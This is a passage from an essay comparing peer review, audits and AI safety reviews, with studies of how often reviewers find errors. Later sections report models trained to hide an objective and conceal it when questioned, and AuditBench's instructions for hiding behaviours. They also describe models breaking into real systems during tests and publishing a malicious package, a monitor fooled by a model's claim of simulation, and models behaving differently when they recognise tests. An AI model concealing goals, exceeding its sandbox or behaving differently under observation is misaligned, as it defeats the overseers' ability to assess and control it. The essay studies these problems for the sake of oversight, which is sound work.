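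Clear rejections were somewhat more consistent. If a clear rejection is a paper that the committee did not mark as a candidate for moving up, the published figures imply that the other committee placed about 22% of these papers at or near acceptance, compared with the 34% expected by chance. On 24 papers, the two committees reached opposite decisions even though each was unanimous.

Some splits arose because one committee found a serious problem the other missed, such as an incorrect proof or a flaw in the method. The chairs eventually rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because of what they considered a fatal flaw. In two more cases, the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal. An AI company's reviewers face the same judgement when they decide whether an objection is significant or critical.

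### Journals and grant panels

Agreement between individual referees is also low. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts and found an average kappa of 0.17. For scores, the average intraclass correlation was 0.34, which means that about a third of the variation came from the manuscripts and the rest from differences between referees. These averages may be too high, because larger studies found less agreement, and Bornmann and colleagues suspect that journals publish small studies mainly when those studies find high agreement. Agreement did not vary significantly with the discipline, the decade or whether referees knew who the authors were.

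The most pessimistic result concerns grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) copied the agency's procedure and had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications. The outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed an application than on the research it proposed. But this was an unusually hard test, because the reviewers didn't have to tell good applications from hopeless ones. The NIH had funded all 25, some at once and others after revision, according to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*.

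The same team measured how discussion affects agreement among reviewers (Carnes and Pier, 2017, *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*). They used Krippendorff's alpha, on which 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Before discussion, agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08. After discussion, agreement within each panel rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05, no better than chance. A team of AI safety reviewers that publishes one agreed rating may likewise look more certain than its members were at the start, and a second team might still reach a different rating.

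Newer studies use ordinary applicants and also find low agreement. In *Why do reviewers disagree?* (2026), Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues analysed 89,284 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found an intraclass correlation of 0.18 to 0.29 for a single review. *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (2026) reports that when two reviewers ranked the same pair of proposals for observing time on the ALMA radio telescope, they agreed on which was better only 56–57% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

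Reviewers can give similar scores without agreeing on which proposals are better. In *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015) looked at 24,897 proposals to a European Union research programme, each scored out of 100 by three people. Scores were typically about 5 points from the proposal's average, which they call good agreement. But of the four Norwegian funders, the Foundation Dam had the smallest gaps between reviewers and also the lowest intraclass correlation. Its reviewers gave most applications similar marks, so even small gaps were enough to make them rank the applications differently.

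### Why reviewers disagree, and when it helps

Reviewers often notice different faults. In *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to split the reviews of 298 papers from the 2021 NeurIPS experiment into separate claims. Only 34% of one committee's claims also appeared in the other committee's reviews, even under a generous definition of a match. Most of the issues (81%) were each raised by only one reviewer. All the papers had been accepted, and the model may have missed some matches, but the overlap would still be small even if it had missed many.

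Ethical concerns overlapped even less. In the 2021 experiment, one committee flagged 23 of the 882 papers for an ethics review and the other flagged 22, but they had only 3 in common. Raw agreement was 96%, but kappa was about 0.11. Flagging a rare danger is closer to an AI safety reviewer's job than ranking papers is, so this small result deserves more attention than it usually gets.

This kind of disagreement helps find flaws if someone combines the reviewers' lists. Two reviewers who each find a different real problem are more useful than two who find the same one. Bornmann and colleagues quote the view that too much agreement is a bad sign because it suggests that some reviewers are redundant. Disagreement becomes harmful when a company hires one reviewer and treats that reviewer's list as complete, or when an editor averages the scores and ignores the comments.

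On the evidence so far, agreement doesn't make a criticism more likely to be right either. Liu and colleagues had an AI model check the committees' claims about 101 of the papers against the papers themselves. The model upheld and refuted claims made by both committees at almost the same rates as claims made by only one. But it checked the final versions, which the authors had been able to revise. Authors may have been especially likely to fix a problem that both committees pointed out, and a correct criticism can look mistaken once the problem is fixed. Shared criticisms may therefore be more reliable than this comparison suggests.

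Reviewers also weigh the same strengths and faults differently. Cortes and Lawrence divided the variation in the 2014 scores into three parts: 1.28 for quality on which reviewers agreed, 1.27 for opinions particular to one reviewer of one paper, and 0.24 for each reviewer's general leniency or harshness. Leniency aside, about half of the variation was individual opinion. They suspected this was partly because the form asked for one overall score covering rigour, clarity, originality and significance. A reviewer who cares most about originality can give a paper a very different score from one who cares most about rigour, even if they agree on every fact about it.

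This kind of disagreement can help if reviewers explain their reasons, since a company can then see that one reviewer considers a gap in the evidence fatal and another does not. When each review is reduced to a single score, the disagreement is mostly noise. METR avoids some of this problem by rating the information, the reasoning and the conclusion separately.

Some disagreement arises because reviewers use the scale differently, which does not help uncover flaws. In the NIH experiment, individual reviewers were consistent in how they turned weaknesses into scores, but they were not consistent with each other, as one of the researchers explains in Hamilton (2018), *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*. Two reviewers could list the same number of weaknesses and give quite different scores. But Hesselberg and colleagues calculated that correcting for harsh and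 lenient reviewers would cut disagreement at the Norwegian funders by only about 1.5%. Most of the disagreement depended on the application, or on how a particular reviewer reacted to it.

Low agreement is therefore a good reason to distrust one reviewer's overall verdict, but not to dismiss a list of objections. But *The present and future of peer review* argues that scientific disagreement is most productive in the open, where people can test the competing views, and that disagreement between referees before publication often gets no such test. The same is true when AI safety reviewers' objections stay inside the company.

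Consistency isn't worth pursuing for its own sake. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees could agree perfectly by accepting the papers with the most references. If errors are unavoidable, Cortes and Lawrence prefer varied errors to a process that always rejects the same kind of paper. For AI safety, the corresponding worry is that every reviewer will accept the same kind of bad argument.

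### Agreement about AI companies

Conference reviewers choose papers for a limited programme and judge partly by taste. AI safety reviewers have no quota and don't consider originality, so they might agree more. But taste doesn't fully explain the NeurIPS results. Liu and colleagues found that the two committees overlapped less on concrete claims that a reader could check against the paper (31%) than on general evaluations (40%), so asking reviewers to stick to checkable facts would not by itself make them raise the same points.

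Several groups grade AI companies' public safety frameworks, but they assess different things on different scales, so a gap between their grades for the same company need not mean that they disagree. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung proposed a rubric in 2024 with seven criteria, each graded from A to F. SaferAI rates companies' risk management, and the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades companies on a broader set of safety practices. A proper test of agreement would have several people apply one rubric to the same frameworks without conferring, though with only a dozen or so frameworks, the result would be imprecise.

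The dispute over how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research is an example of a borderline case. Anthropic's and METR's estimates nearly matched, but they were not independent because METR relied heavily on Anthropic's data. Their verdicts on the company's thresholds alone would suggest a serious disagreement, but much of it arose because the estimates were so close to a threshold.

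## How many known errors reviewers find

METR's reviews give no detection rate, because nobody knows how many flaws Anthropic's reports contained. In planted-error studies, researchers avoid this problem by inserting a known number of mistakes into a paper, sending it to reviewers and counting how many each reviewer reports.

Researchers can only plant mistakes they have thought of, and these may be easier or harder to spot than the mistakes authors actually make. In the main medical studies, researchers also counted the planted mistakes that reviewers found but ignored false alarms, so a reviewer could have got a perfect score by objecting to every sentence.

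### The BMJ trial

In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues sent the same three papers to 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a British general medical journal, over the course of the study. Each paper described a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets which treatment, and contained nine major and five minor planted errors of method. One of the errors in each paper was that the randomisation was biased.

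On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper (29%), 2.71 in the second (30%) and 3.0 in the third (33%). Individual reviewers varied widely. *Keep calm and carry on*, a later article critical of peer review, gives a standard deviation of 1.9 errors for the first paper, so finding only one error or as many as four was common.

*Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), an earlier account of the same trial, describes the conditions in more detail. The researchers took three published papers, removed the authors' names and added the errors. They didn't pay the reviewers, and told them that the papers were part of a study. Two people independently counted the errors reported in each review without knowing whether the reviewer had received training. Their counts matched closely (an intraclass correlation of 0.91), so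 careless marking can't explain the low scores. The reviewers don't seem to have rushed, since *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* reports that a review took just under two hours on average.

The slight rise from the first paper to the third doesn't show that reviewers improved with practice. The papers differed, many reviewers had been trained by the second, and weaker reviewers tended to drop out. Those who stopped after the first paper had found an average of 2.11 of its major errors, compared with 2.67 for those who continued.

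Most reviewers recommended rejecting the first paper, despite missing about seven in ten of the major errors. Schroter and colleagues considered rejection the right verdict for such a bad paper. Of the reviewers who carried on, 70% had recommended it, as had 58% of those who dropped out. Roughly a third of all the reviewers did not recommend rejection, although the paper had nine major errors.

### The effect of training

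The trial tested whether training helps reviewers. One group attended a day-long workshop, another received a package of exercises to work through alone, and a control group got nothing. On the second paper, two to three months later, the self-taught reviewers found 3.14 major errors and the workshop group 2.96, against 2.13 for the control group. Trained reviewers therefore found about one more error out of nine. Training also made reviewers more likely to recommend rejection. The rate was 92% in the self-taught group, 84% in the workshop group and 76% in the control group.

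About six months later, the trained groups still found slightly more errors in the third paper, with 3.37 and 3.18 against 2.71. After adjusting for each reviewer's initial performance, the researchers could no longer distinguish this lead from chance. The benefit may have faded or been too small for the trial to confirm.

Of the workshop participants who answered a question about the quality of their reviews, 81% expected it to improve. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled this trial with three smaller ones and found no effect of training on the overall quality of reviews, although the estimate was imprecise and the trials differed considerably.

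This is a reason not to expect much from a short course for new AI safety reviewers, but it doesn't count against long specialist training. Schroter and colleagues cite earlier observational research in which reviewers with extended training in epidemiology and statistics wrote better reviews, though those reviewers may also have differed in other ways.

### A reviewer's objection

In a similar, earlier experiment at the BMJ, Godlee and colleagues (1998, *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers*) added eight weaknesses to a paper the journal had already accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two weaknesses. One group did not know they were in a study, and the researchers found no significant differences between groups, so the artificial setting probably does not explain the low scores.

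Richard Smith, a former editor of the BMJ, later cited an experiment with eight planted errors, apparently this one, as evidence that peer review doesn't work. None of the reviewers had spotted more than five. One of them, Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, replied in a letter to *Times Higher Education* that she had told the journal the paper had a number of fatal flaws, listed three, and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted a fuller list. They never asked for one. She suspected that many reviewers had done the same, since three fatal flaws are enough to reject a paper and reviewers have other work to do.

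If she is right, these experiments measure how many errors reviewers chose to write down, and reviewers may have noticed more. Schroter and colleagues concede that some of their reviewers may have stopped once they had found enough to justify rejecting the paper.

Reviewers who did not recommend rejection provide a test of the objection, because they had no such reason to stop, and they reported fewer errors. In the BMJ trial, over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection pointed out the biased randomisation. For every paper, fewer than 40% of the other reviewers did.

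In *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (1998), Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues wrote a fake report of a migraine drug trial with 10 major and 13 minor errors. They sent it to all 262 reviewers for a US journal, *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, and got 203 reviews back.

| Recommendation | Reviewers | Major errors reported | Minor errors reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject | 117 | 39% | 25% |
| Revise | 67 | 30% | 22% |
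| Accept | 15 | 17% | 12% |

Unsurprisingly, reviewers who saw more errors were more likely to reject the paper. Some may have stopped reporting errors once they had found enough to reject it, which may explain part of the low counts in that group. Reviewers who accepted the paper can't have stopped for that reason, so early stopping explains almost nothing about the low counts among the rest.

The meaning of a low count depends on the reviewer's verdict. A reviewer who lists three flaws in rejecting a document may have noticed more, whereas one who endorses it has probably listed nearly all the flaws they saw. METR's reviews of Anthropic are endorsements in this sense. METR agreed with the main conclusions and still listed objections as small as a missing word, so it is unlikely to have held back many that it had noticed.

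The purpose of a review also matters. A journal editor deciding whether to publish needs only the verdict, but an AI company that wants to fix its risk report needs a list of the flaws. For the company, a reviewer who notices a flaw but doesn't report it is no more useful than one who misses it.

### Errors that nobody planted

*Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report* (Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues, 2015) used a published report with many real errors instead of artificial ones. The report, on stem-cell treatment for heart failure, contained dozens of discrepancies, which the study defined as pairs of statements that cannot both be true. In one table, for example, patients' oxygen consumption went from 1546 to 1539 millilitres per minute, a change of −7, but the report gave the change as −29.3. The report had already passed peer review, and the journal had reviewed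 its statistics again after critics complained.

The researchers asked 260 readers in seven countries to check the tables and figures for discrepancies, of which there were 39. Together, the readers made 474 of the 10,140 possible detections, or 4.7%. Most readers (82%) missed even the discrepancy that was found most often. The best reader found 26 discrepancies, while 62% of readers found none.

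These readers were a weaker group than a journal's referees. Half were medical students, and the typical reader spent 20 minutes on the task. But those who had published research and spent at least that long still found only 11.5%. This was partly because readers strayed from the task. When asked afterwards what they had been doing, only 30% described looking for discrepancies in both of the paper's first two tables. Many had been reading for the conclusions or comparing the two groups of patients.

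When a study uses real errors, the total number is again unknown. Cole and colleagues knew of 37 discrepancies before they started, and their readers found two more. If others remain, the true detection rate is even lower than 4.7%. Referees also persuaded the researchers that one class of problem did not fit their own definition of a discrepancy, so they dropped it from the count. The researchers could not agree on which discrepancies were the most serious. Anyone scoring a review of an AI risk report would face the same problems, and arithmetic would settle fewer of the disagreements.

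Qualified referees do only slightly better than this on real papers. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which peer reviewers found a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials.

### How often auditors fall short

Financial auditors are also external reviewers. A company hires an accounting firm to check its accounts and give an opinion on whether investors can rely on them. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects some of these audits. Its most serious ordinary finding, a "Part I.A deficiency", means the auditor gave an opinion without enough evidence to support it.

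*Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the largest firms' latest rates, which the PCAOB published in August. The figures for all firms come from a PCAOB announcement, and the 2024 figure was a staff projection.

| Share of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG, PwC) | 26% | 20% | 8% |
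| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| All inspected firms | 46% | 39% | – |

In a separate programme for brokerage audits, inspectors found faults in 66% of those they selected in 2025, down from more than 75% the year before, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

Inspectors mostly pick audits that look risky, so none of these figures is the failure rate of audits in general. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) reports that inspectors chose 48 of Deloitte's 64 inspected audits for their risk in 2025, and that all three deficient audits were among those 48. From 2023 to 2025, the published numbers imply deficiencies in 15% of the audits chosen for risk and 7% of the others, although the second figure is based on only three deficient audits.

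A deficiency also doesn't mean that the accounts were wrong. The rates for the six largest firms work out to 39 deficient audits among the 312 inspected in 2025, while the Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) counts only one inspection that led a company to correct its accounts. The Center represents auditors and has an interest in making this point. Inspectors also often can't tell whether the accounts were wrong, because they see the auditor's files and the company's public statements but have no direct access to its managers or books. Similarly, a reviewer who works only from an AI company's written report may see that the evidence is too weak to support the conclusion but be unable to tell whether the conclusion is false.

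Changes in these figures are hard to interpret because the inspectors' detection rate is unknown. EY's deficiency rate fell from 37% in 2023 to 28% and then to 5%. The firm credits a billion-dollar investment in technology and staff. *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) raises the possibility that the regulator has become more lenient. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced most of the PCAOB's board and cut its budget and staff. The article puts the probability that chance alone produced the Big Four's improvement at 1 in 14,000, so something real changed. But it acknowledges that any explanation is speculative because the inspection process is confidential. The same uncertainty would arise if external reviewers began to find fewer flaws in AI companies' risk reports.

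### Who discovers fraud

Fraud is a harsher test of auditors because it often comes to light later. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004, including Enron and WorldCom. They read roughly 800 news items per case to identify who first exposed it.

Dyck and colleagues report in the full paper that auditors exposed 10% of the frauds, the Securities and Exchange Commission 7%, employees 17%, and journalists and industry-specific regulators 13% each. After the scandals of the early 2000s, a new auditing standard gave auditors more responsibility for finding fraud, and their share rose from 6% to 24%. This suggests that how much reviewers find depends partly on what the rules require them to look for, though auditors had also just seen what could happen to them if they missed a fraud.

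*Occupational Fraud 2026*, from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE, 2026), has more recent figures on a much wider range of cases. It covers 2,402 frauds that ACFE members investigated, in organisations of every size. External audits first detected only 2–3% of these frauds, although 83% of the victim organisations had external audits of their financial statements when the fraud took place. Tips first revealed 43%, and more than half of those tips came from employees. Internal auditors first detected 15%.

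The two studies' results differ mainly because they cover different crimes. Dyck and colleagues looked at frauds large enough to provoke shareholder lawsuits. Nine in ten of the ACFE's cases involved employees stealing or misusing an organisation's assets, typically in amounts smaller than an audit of the company's accounts is meant to catch. Only 6% involved false financial statements. The ACFE also relied on cases from volunteers rather than a random sample.

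Both figures give auditors' share of discovered frauds, not the share of all frauds that auditors detect. They may leave out some of the auditors' successes, because an auditor who stops a company from publishing a false number leaves researchers no scandal to count. The figures do show that a company can have an external reviewer for years while most of its known misconduct comes to light in other ways, often through its own staff.

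### Hidden objectives in AI models

The closest equivalent in AI safety to a planted-error study had teams examine a model instead of a document. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained a language model to have a secret aim and asked four teams to find it.

The secret aim concerned reward models, which are AI models that score a language model's answers during training. The researchers wrote documents claiming that reward models have 52 strange preferences, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate. They trained the language model on these documents, and then trained it to act on many of the preferences. It also began to act on others it had only read about, which suggested it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models and not just a set of separate habits. Finally, they trained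 it not to reveal this aim when asked.

The four teams did not know the model's aim. Three had its training data and its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). They could search the data, examine the model's internal workings and try to provoke behaviour that revealed the aim. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies.

All three teams with fuller access found the hidden aim, and the fourth did not. A detection rate of three in four is far better than any in the medical studies, but four teams are too few to measure it well (the 95% confidence interval is 19% to 99%). The apparent effect of access is also uncertain, because even if access made no difference, there was a one-in-four chance that the one team that failed would be the team with the least access.

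The task was also easier than a real investigation in some ways. The teams knew there was something to find, and the training data contained documents about the preferences the model was exploiting. An aim that arose by accident might leave no such evidence. Because the teams had no normal model to investigate for comparison, the experiment can't show how often they would have raised a false alarm.

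Still, the result matters for outside testing because testers can usually only exchange messages with a model, like the team that failed.

Researchers have since built sets of test models to repeat this kind of experiment. *AuditBench* (2026) is a collection of models with hidden behaviours for comparing auditing techniques. Much of the work goes into hiding those behaviours. Its instructions for rewriting a model's answers are to replace any answer that admits to or hints at the hidden behaviour with something an ordinary assistant might say. If an answer comes too close, the rewrite should change the subject, even if it then seems slightly off-topic.

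The medical experiments involved no concealment of this sort, because the errors were visible in the text. Such concealment also makes it nearly worthless to question the model directly, which is an easy form of review. If a developer has trained a model, deliberately or accidentally, to avoid a topic, the model's denial is no evidence that it has nothing to hide.

### Comparing the results

| Source | What there was to find | Share found | Main limits |
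|---|---|---|---|
| Schroter and colleagues | 9 major errors planted in each of 3 medical papers | 29–33% per reviewer | Unpaid; some may have stopped early; no count of false alarms |
| Godlee and colleagues | 8 weaknesses planted in a medical paper | 25% per reviewer | Only 53% replied; some may have stopped early |
| Baxt and colleagues | 10 major errors planted in an invented paper | 34% per reviewer | One paper at one journal |
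| Cole and colleagues | 39 real discrepancies in a published paper | 4.7% per reader | Half were medical students; true total unknown |
| Ho and Flook | Audit opinions without enough evidence | 8% of inspected Big Four audits in 2025 | Mostly risky audits; not a detection rate |
| Dyck and colleagues | 216 alleged frauds at large US companies | Auditors first exposed 10% | Leaves out undiscovered frauds |
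| ACFE | 2,402 frauds of all kinds | External audits first detected 2–3% | Volunteered cases, mostly theft |
| Marks and colleagues | 1 hidden aim trained into an AI model | 3 of 4 teams | Four teams, who knew there was something to find |

Only the planted-error studies and the hidden-aim experiment measure a detection rate against a known total. The planted-error studies agree well. Across two journals and five papers, a single qualified reviewer reported between a quarter and a third of the major errors.

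An AI safety reviewer may do better than that. METR spent nine weeks on its May 2026 review of Anthropic's argument about automated research, while a BMJ reviewer spent about two hours on a paper. METR also worked as a team and could question the company's staff. But the medical reviewers had well-established standards for a sound randomised trial, and each planted error broke one of them. Reviewers of AI risk reports have few such standards. They also have to notice dangers that the company never mentioned, which is harder than noticing a mistake on the page.

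A company could measure directly how many errors reviewers find by planting some in a draft risk report and sending it to several reviewers who had agreed in advance to be tested this way. Until somebody does, the rates from medicine are a reasonable starting point for estimating how many errors one person would find reading a document alone, but a poor guide to how many a team with weeks of access would find.

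Detection rates also determine how much comfort to take from a review that finds nothing serious. Suppose that, before the review, a risk report is as likely as not to contain one serious flaw, and that the reviewer has a 30% chance of spotting it and never raises a false alarm. If the reviewer reports nothing, the probability that the flaw is there is

(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5) ≈ 0.41

So the clean review lowers the probability only from 50% to 41%. If the reviewer had a 75% chance of spotting the flaw, the probability would fall to 20%. METR's first three reviews of Anthropic's reports found no critical issues. If METR's teams detect serious flaws no better than a single BMJ reviewer does, that is only weak evidence that the reports had none. Nobody has yet measured whether the teams do better.

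## Which flaws review tends to miss

Detection rates are averages, and some errors are much easier to find than others. In all three papers of the BMJ trial, reviewers reported biased randomisation more often than any other error. Schroter and colleagues warned editors that reviewers would miss many major errors, particularly those involving the study's context. A reader can spot biased randomisation by checking the methods section against a familiar rule, but noticing a problem with a study's context presumably takes knowledge that isn't in the paper.

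The counts may exaggerate this difference, because a reviewer who stops after a few fatal flaws would probably mention biased randomisation but not the context.

An extra hour of reading may turn up a mistake in arithmetic, but it will do little to reveal a hazard that nobody wrote down. Reviewers can miss a flaw for at least six reasons:

- the document leaves something out;
- the reviewer shares a mistaken assumption with the author;
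- the company does something different from what the document describes;
- the data are false or selectively reported;
- a test doesn't measure what it is supposed to measure;
- something changes after the review.

### Hazards that nobody listed

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, the Nimrod Review, which reported in 2009. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he blames leaking fuel that ignited on an exposed hot pipe.

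BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team wrote the Nimrod's safety case between 2001 and 2005, with QinetiQ, a defence technology company, as independent adviser. According to the summary in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, proper skill and care would have exposed two catastrophic fire risks, one from the hot pipe's duct and one from the equipment for refuelling in flight. The Review found that the safety case instead "missed the key dangers".

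The ministry did little to challenge the document. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* quotes the Review's complaint that the ministry and QinetiQ "did not ask some intelligent questions", and an extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre holds QinetiQ partly responsible. The Nimrod case is therefore good evidence that having an independent adviser guarantees little. It is weaker evidence about how often a diligent reviewer would miss an unlisted hazard, because these reviewers don't seem to have looked hard.

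Even diligent reviewers find omissions hard to spot. They can assess a listed hazard by reading its entry, but to notice a missing one they need a list of their own. Hopewell and colleagues (2014) studied 93 reports of randomised trials, many of which lacked important details of method, and found that peer reviewers asked for few changes. One such detail is whether the staff who enrolled patients could have known which treatment the next patient would get. Reviewers prompted authors to add this in only 10% of manuscripts, according to *The most important tasks for peer reviewers evaluating a randomized controlled trial*. The same article found that the checks journal editors request most often are not the most important ones, so some omissions may survive because nobody asked reviewers to look for them.

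### Fallacies in real safety cases

A safety case can also list the right hazards but contain bad reasoning about them. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues examined three real safety arguments, one each for letting aircraft over Europe fly closer together vertically, burying radioactive waste in Swiss clay, and managing all European airspace as a single system. Two of the researchers separately marked the reasoning they thought faulty in each argument, then agreed on which of their objections were right.

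| Safety case | Reader A | Reader B | Found by both | Agreed total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical separation of aircraft | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Radioactive waste | 3, of which 1 was mistaken | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Whole airspace | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |

The readers agreed on only 8 of the 45 fallacies, partly because they counted repeats differently. The first safety case repeated one weak inference many times, and reader B marked every instance while reader A marked only a few. But when that type of fallacy is excluded, their lists for the first safety case have nothing in common.

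They labelled five of the 45 as omissions of key evidence, and in each case only one reader had noticed the omission. Five is a small number, but the result fits the evidence from medicine.

Other fallacies were visible in the text itself. For example, the first safety case claimed to have enough evidence that flight-crew training was well designed, and gave four premises in support. Only one was relevant. The other three just showed that specifications existed for various parts of the training.

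Both readers did catch one important gap. The airspace arguments left out what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to a neighbouring region, so the airspace as a whole could be unsafe even if every region was safe. Logicians call this mistake the fallacy of composition, and naming a mistake may make it easier to look for. Greenwell and colleagues later compiled a list of 33 such fallacies for people who write and review safety cases.

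Nobody seems to have run a controlled experiment on how many fallacies readers find in a safety case that contains a known number of them, so we don't know how much the list helps. *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues, 2016) notes that reviewers look for fallacies by hand, which takes expensive expertise, and proposes using software to detect them.

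### Assumptions that reviewers share

Reviewers look harder for errors when they dislike or doubt the result. In a trial by Emerson and colleagues, 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals assessed a paper that existed in two versions, identical except that one reported a positive finding and the other reported no difference between treatments. *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary from the European Association of Science Editors (EASE), reports that reviewers found more errors in the no-difference version and rated the positive version's methods higher. Someone who already thinks current AI models are fairly harmless may likewise accept an argument they would pick apart if it reached the opposite conclusion.

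Reviewers may also miss flaws in a theory they share with the author. In *Assessment of Errors in Peer Reviews Published With Articles in The BMJ*, Arthur rated the published reviews of 12 articles on a five-point scale. The median was 4.5 for handling errors in the study itself, but only 2 for questioning the beliefs behind it, such as whether a diagnostic category made sense or how the treatment was supposed to work. Arthur appears to have been the only rater and had no list of the errors present, so the 4.5 doesn't contradict the low detection rates in the BMJ trial. The gap between the two scores is more informative, though it still depends on one person's judgement of a few articles.

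Some assumptions are almost impossible to avoid. The Swiss waste argument covers at least ten million years, but it includes only intrusions by people with today's technology or something moderately better. Greenwell and colleagues pointed this out and admitted it was difficult to imagine an alternative. An AI company makes a similar assumption if its risk report covers only the kinds of misuse people have already thought of.

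### When practice differs from the description

In 2026, Anthropic discovered that some of its own safety tests had not run as their written instructions described.

Anthropic measures how well Claude can hack by asking it to break into a fictional company and steal secret text. The instructions stated that everything was a simulation and that Claude had no internet access. But in some tests built by an outside partner, Irregular, the internet connection was open, and Claude broke into the systems of real organisations. One model, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular.

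A reviewer would have concluded from the instructions that Claude was offline, and learned from the scores how often it stole the text. They could have found the mistake only by checking the network logs, reading the full transcripts or trying to connect from inside the test. As with the handover between air traffic regions, the problem arose at the boundary between two organisations' responsibilities.

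The problem came to light after OpenAI, a competitor of Anthropic, disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped from an isolated test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic began searching its own records two days later, and by the next day it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. It could initially reach only two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

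The search had missed a set of transcripts. In August, while gathering material for METR to investigate, Anthropic found that the tests in these transcripts also had internet access, and that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into real systems in January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious. The prospect of an outside review therefore helped uncover an incident before the investigation began.

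### False and selected data

Peer reviewers usually take an author's data on trust, and checking only whether a conclusion follows from the evidence won't reveal that the evidence is invented. *Peer Review*, an article on the practice in medical publishing, describes how *Science* published two fraudulent stem cell papers by Hwang Woo-Suk after its reviewers had passed them. Greenwell and colleagues left deliberate deception out of their list of fallacies because they assumed safety arguments don't contain it.

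Selective treatment of evidence is harder to recognise because every figure may be true. For instance, the flaw in Anthropic's handling of its staff survey was that it followed up only the alarming answers.

Data can also mislead a company that has not tampered with them. In July, Anthropic judged the break-ins to be closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values. It relied on the models' written reasoning, which repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and conceded that it should not have made such strong claims based on the models' own statements.

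An experiment helped change Anthropic's mind. Researchers took the outputs Mythos 5 had received during its incident and showed them one at a time, without the rest of the transcript, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised such evidence only three times, or about 1% of the time. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue.

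One of Anthropic's automated monitors, which checks a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have made the same mistake. When Anthropic ran it on the Mythos 5 transcript, it accepted the claim that the environment was simulated and did not flag the transcript.

### Tests that a model recognises

Evaluation awareness means that a model behaves differently because it recognises a test. This undermines a safety test even if the testers run it perfectly and report the results honestly. METR raised this possibility about the tests of Opus 4.6.

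There is direct evidence that models answer differently depending on who seems to be asking. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an experiment by Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, that varied the user's identity but kept the tasks the same. The effects were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers to people they took for employees of AI companies. Older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user. According to Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, newer models no longer do so visibly.

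A simple calculation shows why a reviewer can't detect this from results. Suppose a model recognises 95% of tests and behaves perfectly in them, but misbehaves 2% of the time when it thinks a situation is real. Its measured rate of misbehaviour is

0.05 × 2% = 0.1%

Suppose two models each misbehave in 0.1% of tests. One recognises some tests and behaves better in them, while the other never recognises tests and misbehaves 0.1% of the time everywhere. In real use, the first misbehaves 20 times as often, or 2% of the time, provided that it doesn't mistake real use for a test. Running more tests would measure the 0.1% more precisely but wouldn't reveal this difference.

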